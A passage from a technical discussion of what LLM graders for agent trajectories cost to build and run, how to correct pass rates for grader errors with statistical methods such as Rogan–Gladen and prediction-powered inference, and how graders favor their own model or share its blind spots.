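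The rubrics cost far more than the test. Two engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it and an original author of the paper checked it, which took "many tens of hours" per paper. At 40 hours per rubric and $100 an hour, 20 rubrics would cost $80,000. Human graders would need the same rubrics, so this expense doesn't affect the cost comparison between human and LLM graders.

### Other published figures

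Few developers or researchers publish what their graders cost to build. Some give the price of model calls or the annotators' hours, but hardly any give the engineering time per round.

Existing accounts differ greatly in how long a label takes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups decide whether research reports and coding trajectories met individual rubric items, then settled the disagreements. Ma and colleagues compare the labelling costs of earlier collections, including Who&When and TRAIL, in which people located errors in agents' trajectories. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students checked short answers against known correct ones.

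| Labels | Human time | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld-Pro*: every step of 305 trajectories | over 5,000 hours | over 16 hours |
| TRAIL: errors in a trajectory | not totalled | about 115 minutes |
| Who&When: errors in 184 trajectories | 84 hours | 27 minutes |
| Peng and colleagues: 2,458 rubric items | about 500 hours | 12 minutes |
| *Flaw or Artifact?*: 10,800 short answers | about 18 hours | 6 seconds |

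Ma and colleagues put TRAIL's cost at about $38 per trajectory, close to the $30 in the refund example. The students who labelled short answers received $75 each, or about 2 cents per label, so a developer can't use the cost per label for short answers to estimate what they will pay for trajectories.

Preliminary trials can take more time and money than the experiments that are published. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of model graders on question answering, lists 26 hours of human annotation for its final experiments and about 50 more for earlier trials. It spent $24 on OpenAI's models for the final experiments and about $100 for the trials. If other projects are similar, a budget that covers only the final experiments is too small by a factor of about three or more.

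The price of running a grader can also decide which one a team uses. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 texts to tune their grader and another 108 to test it. Claude Opus 5 matched their labels best on both sets, but it was too expensive to run on all their data, so they chose the cheaper Kimi. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports paying experts $48,700 to prepare and clean its data. Another 18 experts checked its grader over several rounds, but the $48,700 doesn't cover their work.

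### What raises and lowers the running cost

*SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, breaks the price of model calls into parts and warns that grading can dominate an experiment's budget. For one pass over a set of trajectories, it comes to

cost = items × calls per item × retries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

"Retries" is a multiplier of at least 1 for calls that have to be repeated. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) gives a simple cost example. Its grader makes one call per turn of a support conversation, with about 3,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 400 output tokens at $12 per million. That costs 1.4 cents per turn, or about $6.60 for 469 turns.

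A developer will usually pay for many grading passes. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests graders of video, having 17 models grade 630 pairs once cost $340.16, and every variation of the experiment required another pass.

A grader costs much more to run when it has to read the same material many times. *PaperBench*'s grader used about 50 million input tokens per attempt, because each of its hundreds of calls included the paper and the relevant files again. The final grader in *OSWorld-Pro* read each trajectory once and used about 145,000. Asking several questions in one call saves money, but Peng and colleagues found that it also made graders less accurate. Starace and colleagues tried merging the finer requirements of a rubric into larger ones. On one attempt this cut the cost to a tenth and changed the score only slightly, but in other cases it worked badly. They also suggest grading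 only the code, without running it. This reduces the cost to $10, but for o1 the scores correlated only weakly with the full ones, at 0.48.

**Evidence gathering.** An agentic grader may reread its whole context at every step. If a trajectory has 50,000 tokens, about the average for the coding agents in Peng et al., and each tool result adds 2,000, a grader that takes ten steps reads 590,000 tokens. That is nearly 12 times as many as a grader that reads the trajectory once. The bill rises by less than that, because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. Delays also build up because later checks have to wait for earlier ones, as You et al. point out. On DevAI, however, the agentic grader cost hardly more than the plain one.

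Taking three votes instead of one triples the price of a verdict. In the refund example, this raises the break-even point only from about 730 to 790, because each verdict costs so little. With o1 on *PaperBench*, three votes would cost $2,490, twice the assumed price of a human expert. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting helped, but each additional vote helped less.

You et al. suggest starting with a light check and escalating weak cases to more tools, other agents or people. If people read a share q of the trajectories, the average running cost is m + qh. In the refund example, sending 10% to people raises this cost from $0.50 to $3.50 and moves the break-even point to about 815. Sending 30% moves the break-even point to about 1,050. Escalation improves accuracy only if the grader has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. If it passes an unconfirmed refund with high confidence,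 that case is never escalated, so the developer also has to test the escalation rule against human labels.

A code check, such as a query that looks for a refund in the orders table, costs almost nothing. It saves little on model calls, which were already cheap, but people no longer have to label the cases it settles. Ma and colleagues built their puzzles from small tasks with known answers, so code could label every step of 5,200 trajectories and can do so again whenever a new model replaces the old one. This works only where somebody can specify the right answer in advance, which is possible for an escape room but not for a support agent's tone.

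**Cheaper labels.** Labels are the largest part of the set-up cost, so saving on them has the most effect. Pisupati and colleagues had three people label the first 15 trajectories and one person label each of the others. If the refund developer used one label instead of two for the development set, the set-up cost would fall to $15,600 and the break-even point to about 530. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding trajectories, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each full trajectory and decided on the labels. The two people agreed well, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both had seen the same draft, which may have swayed them in the same direction. *Metric Match* (2026) proposes choosing a subset of cases for people to label. This is most useful where experts are expensive, and the paper cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

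### Is model grading far cheaper?

The usual comparison sets the price or time of one model verdict against one human verdict. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), for example, cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which model grading took 96% less time than expert grading. A figure like that describes a grader that already exists. The refund grader looks even better by this measure, since $0.50 is 98% less than $30. Including the set-up cost gives a different picture:

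| Trajectories graded | Average cost of a verdict | Compared with $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $43.70 | 46% more |
| 1,000 | $22.10 | 26% less |
| 5,000 | $4.82 | 84% less |
| 30,900 | $1.20 | 96% less |

The shop would have to grade about 30,900 trajectories without a single revalidation before it saved 96%.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) is more explicit about what its cost comparison omits. People labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416, and GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28. Both figures exclude the cost of designing the task, which is reasonable because the model received the same guidelines as the people. But 1,200 of the human labels served as the reference for testing the results. At the study's rate, those labels cost about $100, more than three times the $28 spent on the model.

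Savings are also smaller when people keep part of the work. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* cites a second study, by Ahmed and colleagues, in which models could replace 9% to 33% of the manual labelling in software engineering if people handled the cases where the model was unsure. The shop would need about 2,300 trajectories to break even if the refund grader could replace 33% of human reading, and about 9,800 if it could replace 9%.

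Human grading also has hidden costs. Peng and colleagues tried out several professional annotation teams, chose the most accurate ones and trained them further before the real work began. Catching annotators' mistakes also requires paying for a second annotator.

Whether the grader is worth building depends most on what the shop needs. If it only needs the agent's overall pass rate, one person could read a random sample of 400 conversations for $12,000. If the pass rate is near 80%, the estimate would be within about 4 percentage points, and the sample would cost little more than half as much as setting up the grader. The grader is the better choice when the shop needs a verdict on every conversation or often tests new versions of its agent. The shop could also combine the grader's verdicts with a smaller human sample, although the grader's accuracy limits how many human labels this saves.

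## Correcting scores for the grader's errors

Suppose the shop tests a new support agent on 1,000 refund conversations, and the original grader passes 700 of them. That grader passes 95% of good refunds but also half of the bad ones, so many of the 700 are probably failures. The developer can estimate how many, but would have to read the conversations to tell which ones.

### Working back from the pass rate

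Let θ be the agent's true success rate, p the grader's pass rate, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader passes a share Se of the good refunds and a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones, so

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Solving this for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the new agent, it gives (0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.45, or about 44% good refunds. In a sample of 1,000, the 444 good refunds would produce 422 passes and the 556 bad ones would produce 278, which add up to the 700 passes observed at a 70% pass rate.

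With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high for any agent that succeeds less than 91% of the time. It also understates the differences between agents. Because the denominator is 0.45, a true improvement of 10 points raises the raw pass rate by only 4.5 points.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity, which the developer estimated from only 20 bad refunds:

| Bad refunds caught, out of 20 | Specificity | Corrected success rate |
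|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 44% |
| 12 | 60% | 55% |

If the grader had caught two more or two fewer bad refunds in that sample, the result would have moved by more than 10 points. If it had passed only 45% of the new conversations, the formula would have given −11%. A negative result means that chance or a change in the grader's error rates has made the numbers inconsistent. If Se + Sp equals 1, the grader passes good and bad work equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula's denominator is zero.

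### Reporting the uncertainty

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes account of both samples. It is based on this approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

N is the number of conversations that only the model graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. Lee and colleagues also adjust the rates slightly for small samples. For the refund agent, with N = 1,000, m₀ = 20 and m₁ = 80, their 95% interval runs from 14% to 68%. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the 20 labelled failures, so labelling more failures would narrow the interval a lot. Grading a million conversations with the model would narrow it by less than 2 points.

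Lee and colleagues therefore suggest choosing how many successes and failures to label. Under their rule, people would label about 58 failures and 42 successes for the refund grader, which would reduce the margin of error from roughly 28 points to 18. At the shop's failure rate, however, they would have to read about 290 randomly chosen conversations to find 58 failures.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 200 labels, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A developer who reports a corrected score should also report the raw pass rate, the two error rates and the number of labels used to estimate each, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.

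The developer could also ignore the grader and have people read 100 of the new agent's conversations, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this, given the same number of human labels and unlimited model verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and at that level the correction helps only for agents that succeed about half the time. At 90%, it helps for true success rates between 17% and 83%. They tested seven graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another comparison of chat models, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

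The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the developer can reuse old labels. The 100 labelled conversations came from an agent that succeeded 80% of the time. The correction still works for the new agent, which succeeds far less often, as long as the grader passes the same share of good refunds and fails the same share of bad ones for both agents.

### Grading everything and checking a random part

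If the developer can afford new labels, there is a better method that doesn't need the old error rates. The grader scores all 1,000 conversations, and people label a random 100 of them. Suppose the results for those 100 are:

| | People: pass | People: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 45 | 28 |
| **Grader: fail** | 2 | 25 |

The grader passed 73 of these conversations and people passed 47, so the grader was 26 points too generous. Subtracting 26 points from its overall pass rate of 70% gives an estimate of 44%. In symbols, with vᵢ for the grader's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), yᵢ for the human label, N for all conversations and n for the labelled ones:

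estimate = (1/N) Σ vᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − vⱼ)

The first sum covers all conversations and the second covers the labelled ones. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, because the random sample measures the grader's average error directly.

A bad grader can still make the estimate noisier than the labels alone, so a refined version gives the verdicts a weight λ:

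estimate = (1/n) Σ yⱼ + λ × [(1/N) Σ vᵢ − (1/n) Σ vⱼ]

In the labelled sample, 45 of the grader's 73 passes (62%) and 2 of its 27 fails (7%) were good refunds. The best weight is the difference between these shares, 0.54. By chance, the sample contained slightly more passes than the full set, 73% against 70%, so the estimate falls from the human figure of 47% to 47% + 0.54 × (70% − 73%) = 45%. The developer can get the same answer by applying the two shares to the full set's 700 passes and 300 fails, which gives 700 × 45/73 + 300 × 2/27, or about 454 good refunds out of 1,000.

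For the same 1,000 verdicts and 100 new labels, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 47% | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 44% | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 45% | ±9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 40% | ±21 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate error rates and doesn't use the fact that 47 of the 100 conversations were good. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the same order holds in general for large samples: the weighted version has the smallest variance any standard estimator can achieve with pass/fail verdicts, followed by the full-weight version and then Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations of a grader with 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen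 intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted ones.

However, this method can't safely reuse labels from another agent. On the old agent's conversations, the grader passed 86% and people passed 80%. Subtracting that 6-point difference from the new agent's 70% would give 64%, far above the 44% from Rogan–Gladen. The grader wrongly passes half of all bad refunds, so it inflates the score more for an agent that produces more of them. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this bias in simulations where the labelled and graded sets have different success rates.

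The labelled sample doesn't have to give every conversation the same chance. The developer might want people to read more of the passes, because the grader's passes are less reliable than its fails. The estimate then becomes

estimate = (1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)]

mᵢ is the predicted chance that conversation i is good, based on the verdict and perhaps on other features such as length. φᵢ is the chance that people label the conversation, and Rᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if not. If φᵢ is 1/20, a labelled conversation's correction counts 20 times. This method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, remains unbiased even when the predictions are poor. But the developer has to fix the chances in advance, give every conversation some chance, and never use a conversation's own label to predict it. Reading whichever conversations look suspicious breaks these rules.

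*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a design of this kind to plan how many human ratings a study needs, with more of them where model ratings are poor predictors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and allows those rates to differ between groups of outputs.

### What the verdicts add to a human label

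The model verdicts help more the better they predict the labels. If the correlation between the two is r, the verdicts account for a share r² of the variance in the labels. With unlimited verdicts, the developer knows the average verdict exactly, so the only uncertainty left comes from the variation in the labels that the verdicts don't predict. The variance of the estimate falls from θ(1 − θ)/n to θ(1 − θ)(1 − r²)/n, which is what the developer would get from n/(1 − r²) labels and no grader.

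| Grader | r | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Original refund grader | 0.52 | 137 |
| Best grader on Lù and colleagues' web tasks | 0.66 | 179 |
| Revised refund grader, on its held-out set | 0.72 | 210 |
| A nearly perfect grader | 0.95 | 1,026 |

Without a grader, the shop needs about 400 human labels to measure its old agent's success rate to within 4 points. With the original grader it would need about 290, saving roughly $3,200, and with the revised grader about 190, saving $6,300. These savings don't account for the cost of the model calls. A shop that only wants success rates would need several evaluations to recover the grader's $21,600 set-up cost.

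High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the grader passes a random 90% of its attempts, the verdicts match 82% of the labels, but their correlation with the labels is zero, so using them doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### Why a weaker grader can at most double the labels

Developers most want help with grading when an agent is better than any earlier one. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that model graders can help only a little in this situation. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

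- The labels and the verdicts are both pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of the agent's attempts, and the estimate uses only the labels and verdicts, with no other information about the tasks.
- The estimate must be unbiased whatever the grader's error rates are.
- The grader agrees with the labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds.

Under these assumptions, r² is at most 1/2, so using the grader's scores can at most double the effective number of labels. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate in this setting.

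An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose an agent handles 90 of 100 refunds correctly. A grader that is no more accurate than the agent makes at least 10 mistakes. These do the least harm if the grader catches all 10 bad refunds but also rejects 10 good ones. Every pass is correct, but half of the 20 fails are wrong, so the developer still needs labels to estimate what share of the fails are really bad. The variance per label drops from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so one label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the grader. If the grader instead passed 5 bad refunds and failed 5 good ones, one label would be as informative as only 1.25. In the best case the ratio is 2θ, where θ is the agent's success rate, so it approaches 2 as θ approaches 1.

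The labels are meant to measure the agent's few failures, but a grader that makes at least as many errors as the agent obscures them. Raising the accuracy of both doesn't help. A grader that is right 99% of the time still makes as many mistakes as an agent that succeeds 99% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on two tests of language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain from the strongest graders of 2024 stayed below a factor of two except when they graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared pairs of chat answers, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. The gain was larger when the grader gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and slightly exceeded two for one model that was about 5% less accurate than the grader.

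The last assumption often fails for agents, because checking a refund can be much easier than handling one. A grader that can query the orders table might be right 99% of the time about an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises to 2/ε. The revised refund grader made 9 mistakes in 100 conversations and the agent made 20, so ε is 0.45 and the limit is about 4.4. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher gain, and the actual gain was 2.1.

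The limit also doesn't apply to weak agents. Lù and colleagues' best grader agreed with the experts far more often than the web agents succeeded, yet combined with its grades, each expert label was worth only as much as 1.8 labels used alone. Sampling separately from different groups of tasks might help a little, but in Dorner and colleagues' experiments with strong models, graders rarely improved on such a sample by more than a factor of two either.

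A developer can also avoid the limit by assuming that the grader's error rates on other agents apply to this one. Rogan–Gladen can then correct the score using only the verdicts, with no new labels. If the assumption is wrong, the corrected score is biased, and collecting more verdicts makes the developer more confident in it without removing the bias.

### Error rates that differ between agents

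Agents produce different trajectories, so a new agent's failures may be harder for the grader to catch than the old agent's. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive how far this throws off the Rogan–Gladen correction. They assume that the grader treats identical trajectories identically, whichever agent produced them. If Se₀ and Sp₀ are the rates from the labelled set, and Seₐ and Spₐ are the grader's true rates for agent a, then with enough data the corrected score is wrong by

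biasₐ = [θₐ(Seₐ − Se₀) + (1 − θₐ)(Sp₀ − Spₐ)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)

The first term is the effect of the grader passing more or fewer of the agent's successes than expected, and the second is the effect of it missing more or fewer of the agent's failures. The two can cancel out. The denominator magnifies any remainder, so when the grader is poor, a small difference in error rates causes a large bias.

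Suppose the shop compares two agents. On agent A, the grader has the same 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity as on the labelled set. Agent B's failures are subtler, and the grader catches only 40% of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Grader's specificity | 50% | 40% |
| Raw pass rate | 77% | 79% |
| Corrected rate | 60% | 65% |

Agent B's bias is 0.45 × 0.10 / 0.45, or 10 points. This exceeds the true difference of 5 points, so the corrected scores wrongly put B ahead. The raw scores already favored B by about 2 points, and the correction increased that lead to 5.

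Taking more votes from the same grader may not help. If its votes are independent and it catches a subtle failure 40% of the time, a majority of three catches that failure only 35% of the time. For a failure it catches 60% of the time, the majority's rate is 65%. Majority voting therefore widens the gap in catch rates between easy and hard failures.

Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on four semi-synthetic agents in 250 repeated simulations. The correction used the labelled set's exact average error rates, so its remaining bias came from applying those averages to other agents. The bias reached 24.5 percentage points for one agent. Only 1.6% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly.

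A simulation then tested a random human audit, in which people label some of each agent's trajectories and the developer applies augmented inverse-probability weighting. The largest bias fell below 0.3 points, and 94% to 95% of the intervals contained the true rate. The audit works because it measures the grader's errors on the agent being scored, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the grader makes the same errors on another agent.

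The simulations show that the failure can happen and that the audit fixes it, but they don't show how often real agents differ this much. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a test with real agents and live graders. To motivate the method, they cite an earlier analysis of Lù and colleagues' public data, but they did not rerun that analysis. It found that three graders' sensitivity fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of trajectories to 18–48% on the longest third. Long trajectories may also involve harder tasks, so length itself may not be the cause of the drop.

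There is firmer evidence from a test without agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He measured each grader by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one:

| Subject and grader | Answers by Gemma 3 | Answers by Qwen 2.5 |
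|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and the difference was too large to be chance. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In mathematics, the graders' error rates were more similar for the two models, and the correction worked better.

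Fiedler therefore advises measuring the grader's error rates separately on each model before sharing them between models. If the rates clearly differ, the developer shouldn't share them. If the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing may be reasonable, but a small sample can easily miss a difference that matters. This check requires labels from every model, which removes part of the saving that made the Rogan–Gladen correction attractive.

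### Auditing agents for a ranking

The developer could try to keep using the old labels by estimating separate error rates for different types of trajectory. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. They counted a group as covered if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. As the number of labels rose from 600 to 4,800, the average share of the new agent's trajectories in covered groups rose from 21% to 80%, and the average error of the corrected success rate fell from 19 points to 8. A random audit of 12% of the new agent's trajectories had an error of about 2 points throughout. The paper doesn't give the number of trajectories in that 12%, so we can't tell from these results which method needs fewer labels.

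If some trajectories have no labels and an audit isn't possible, the developer can report a range. Suppose 20% of the new agent's conversations are exchanges, which the labelled set doesn't cover. The other 80% are refunds, and successful refunds make up 44.5% of all conversations. The overall success rate then lies between 44.5%, if every exchange failed, and 64.5%, if every exchange succeeded. Sampling error widens this range.

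An audit can also go wrong if the developer checks the results after each label and stops as soon as one agent seems to be ahead. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a check after every one of 3,000 trajectories. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of these audits. A confidence sequence, a type of interval that remains valid however often it is checked, did so in 99.5%, but it is wider. A developer who wants the narrower interval has to choose the number of labels in advance and wait for all of them.

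Another mistake is to treat related tasks as independent. In a simulation with eight equally good coding agents and 400 tasks from 40 software projects, this led in 19% of runs to a false claim that one agent was better than another. The rate fell to 3.5% when the analysis accounted for tasks from the same project tending to succeed or fail together.

When the evidence doesn't show which of two agents is better, a ranking can give each a range of places. An agent's best place is one plus the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse. If the shop's audit doesn't show whether A or B is better, both get the range first to second, and the shop can choose between them on price or speed.

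To reduce the margin of error on the difference between A and B to 5 points, the shop would need about 750 human labels per agent without a grader. With unlimited verdicts from the refund grader, it would need about 580 per agent, which would cost nearly $35,000 in total at $30 a label. Running both agents on the same tasks, and labelling the same tasks for each, could reduce the number of labels needed because the agents would then face equally difficult customers.

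## Errors the grader shares with the agent it grades

Suppose agent B runs on the same language model as the shop's grader, agent A runs on another company's model, and the grader gives B the higher pass rate. B may handle refunds better, but the grader might also catch fewer of B's failures because they share a model. It may score its own model's output higher than the quality warrants, a tendency called self-preference, which Dorner and colleagues warn can distort comparisons between models. Or it may overlook mistakes that its model would also make, such as treating "ok, whatever" as a confirmation, no matter which agent makes them.

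The right response depends on the cause. Switching to another company's grader may remove self-preference, but it won't fix a blind spot if that company's model reads "ok, whatever" the same way. If B really is better, switching to a grader that favors A would make the ranking worse.

### Separating favoritism from blind spots

Human labels can rule out the possibility that B is simply better. Suppose people find 100 bad refunds by each agent, and the grader wrongly passes 50 of B's and 30 of A's. All 200 refunds are bad, so B's quality can't explain the difference. The types of mistake can:

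| Type of failure | B's failures | Wrongly passed | A's failures | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague confirmation | 75 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong item | 25 | 5 | 75 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 30 |

The grader passes 60% of the vague confirmations and 20% of the wrong items for both agents. B benefits only because it makes more vague confirmations, which the grader passes more often. If the grader had passed 60% of B's vague confirmations but only 30% of A's, self-preference would be the more likely explanation.

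A developer can also test whether the grader is responding to B's wording. The other company's model rewrites B's messages in its own words, leaving the actions and tool results unchanged, and the grader scores both versions. If the grader is stricter with the rewrite, the wording affected its score. People should read some of the rewrites, because the grader could also become stricter if a rewrite made the missing confirmation more obvious.

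### Experiments that control for quality

Early work had trouble separating a grader's bias toward its own outputs from a preference those outputs deserved. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested models on news summaries. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), it showed that leading models recognize and favor their own outputs, and that stronger recognition goes with stronger bias. Further training (fine-tuning) increased both, which suggests that recognition causes the preference. However, a news story has no single correct summary, so it is hard to say how much of the preference was deserved. *Breaking the Mirror* uses labels from uninvolved models to decide which preferences were justified, then tries to suppress the others by changing the grader's internal activations.

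*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures how much a grader favors itself by subtracting a "gold judgment", a stand-in for the response's true quality, from the score the grader gives its own response. If the grader gives its own response 8 and the gold judgment is 7, the difference is 1. Better responses raise both numbers, so quality cancels out. A team using absolute scores would also have to subtract the grader's usual generosity, since a grader that gives every agent an extra point isn't favoring itself. If the gold judgments come from other models, they may contain the same mistakes as the grader's scores, which the difference won't show.

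*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how a grader treats its own answers with how it treats answers from models of similar capability, to separate self-preference from uncertainty about the right answer. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, correcting for this baseline removed 98.76% of the apparent self-preference on average. The graders had mostly struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, however, 7 of the 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

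The MMLU result surprised the researchers because the questions have objective answers. A blind spot may partly explain it. Two equally capable models can choose different wrong options, and a grader is likely to accept the option it would have chosen itself. Removing this effect would require matching the models' wrong answers as well as their capability, as in the refund table. The baseline also changed which graders looked most biased. On code, Qwen2.5-72B went from third-least biased to most biased, so a developer who chose a grader by the raw figures could have chosen badly.

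Rubrics don't eliminate self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as a ratio, which is above 1 when a grader is more generous to its own outputs. The researchers tested three possible explanations on programming problems from LiveCodeBench and health conversations from HealthBench. One was familiarity, measured by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was only 1.03 for health answers but still 1.48 for programs, so familiarity can't explain the bias in code.

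Recognition was a better predictor. When graders identified a program as their own, the ratio was 1.88. Recognition isn't necessarily the cause, because the programs a grader recognizes are probably the most typical of its model and may contain its most typical mistakes. The bias also grew with output length on both sets, perhaps because longer outputs are harder to evaluate.

### Relatives and look-alikes

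Graders may also favor their relatives. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that they tend to give higher scores to models of the same family. It proposes a regression that estimates the quality of the models and the biases of the graders at the same time. A small version of the idea needs two agents and two graders:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader on A's model | 82% | 70% |
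| Grader on B's model | 74% | 72% |

Agent A leads by 12 points with one grader and by 2 with the other. Each grader scored both agents, so differences in strictness cancel out, and the 10-point difference between the two leads is the two graders' favoritism added together. If neither grader is biased against its own model, A's true lead is between 2 and 12 points. Only human labels can narrow that range. The table also doesn't show whether the graders prefer their own model's wording or miss errors they share with it.

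A model's family only roughly predicts the mistakes it makes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much two models' mistakes overlap, using a score similar to Cohen's kappa called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so their answers would match about 65% of the time. If their answers actually match 78% of the time, their agreement beyond chance is (0.78 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 37% of the maximum possible. This example uses only the models' chosen answers, while CAPA uses the probabilities they assign to each option.

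Goel and colleagues found that graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A grader can therefore be too generous even to a model from another company. The study also found that more advanced models were more likely to share blind spots, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*. If this continues, it will become harder to find graders whose blind spots differ from those of the agents they grade.

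Training data can also link a grader to an agent. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a small open model on sample conversations written by the grader's model. The new agent may pick up the grader's phrasing and its tolerance for vague confirmations. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias "preference leakage" in a paper of that name. They trained student models on text from larger models and found that the larger models, when used as graders, favored their own students. *Beyond the Surface* also identifies the grader's post-training data as an influence on self-preference. Since developers often don't disclose what they trained a model on, comparing the grader's and agent's mistakes on labelled cases is a safer test than comparing company names.

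### Shared errors on trajectories

These experiments use short answers, programs and conversations, and self-preference may be weaker or stronger when the grader reads trajectories. Much of the text in a trajectory comes from tools and customers, which leaves less of the agent's own style for a grader to recognize. But trajectories are also long, and self-preference grew with length in the rubric study.

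Among Lù and colleagues' web agents, the GPT-4o grader overrated the agent built on GPT-4o less than the one built on Qwen2.5-VL. A comparison of two agents can't rule out self-preference, because the Qwen agent's failures may have been harder to spot. But barring graders from judging agents built on their own model wouldn't have prevented the larger error, which was overrating the Qwen agent.

There is also evidence that different graders make the same mistakes on trajectories. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Lù and colleagues' data that compared three graders on trajectories of similar length with the same human label, so that neither length nor the true result could produce the overlap. The graders' errors were still related, scoring between 0.41 and 0.70 on a measure where 0 means unrelated. Two of the three graders ran on the same underlying model.

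### Grading work that the grader could not do

Blind spots are likely to be worst on tasks that the grader can't do itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with human judgments of whether 1,200 model responses were correct. A grader's ability to answer a question was closely linked to its ability to grade other models' answers to it. Some graders agreed well with people overall but did poorly on the questions they couldn't answer.

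A grader's average accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose a grader can do 80 of 100 tasks and judges 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If an agent's 20 failures are spread evenly across the tasks, 4 of them fall on the ones the grader can't do, and the grader catches 88% of the failures. But if the agent has the same weaknesses as the grader, 15 of its 20 failures might fall on those tasks, and the grader would catch only about 69%.

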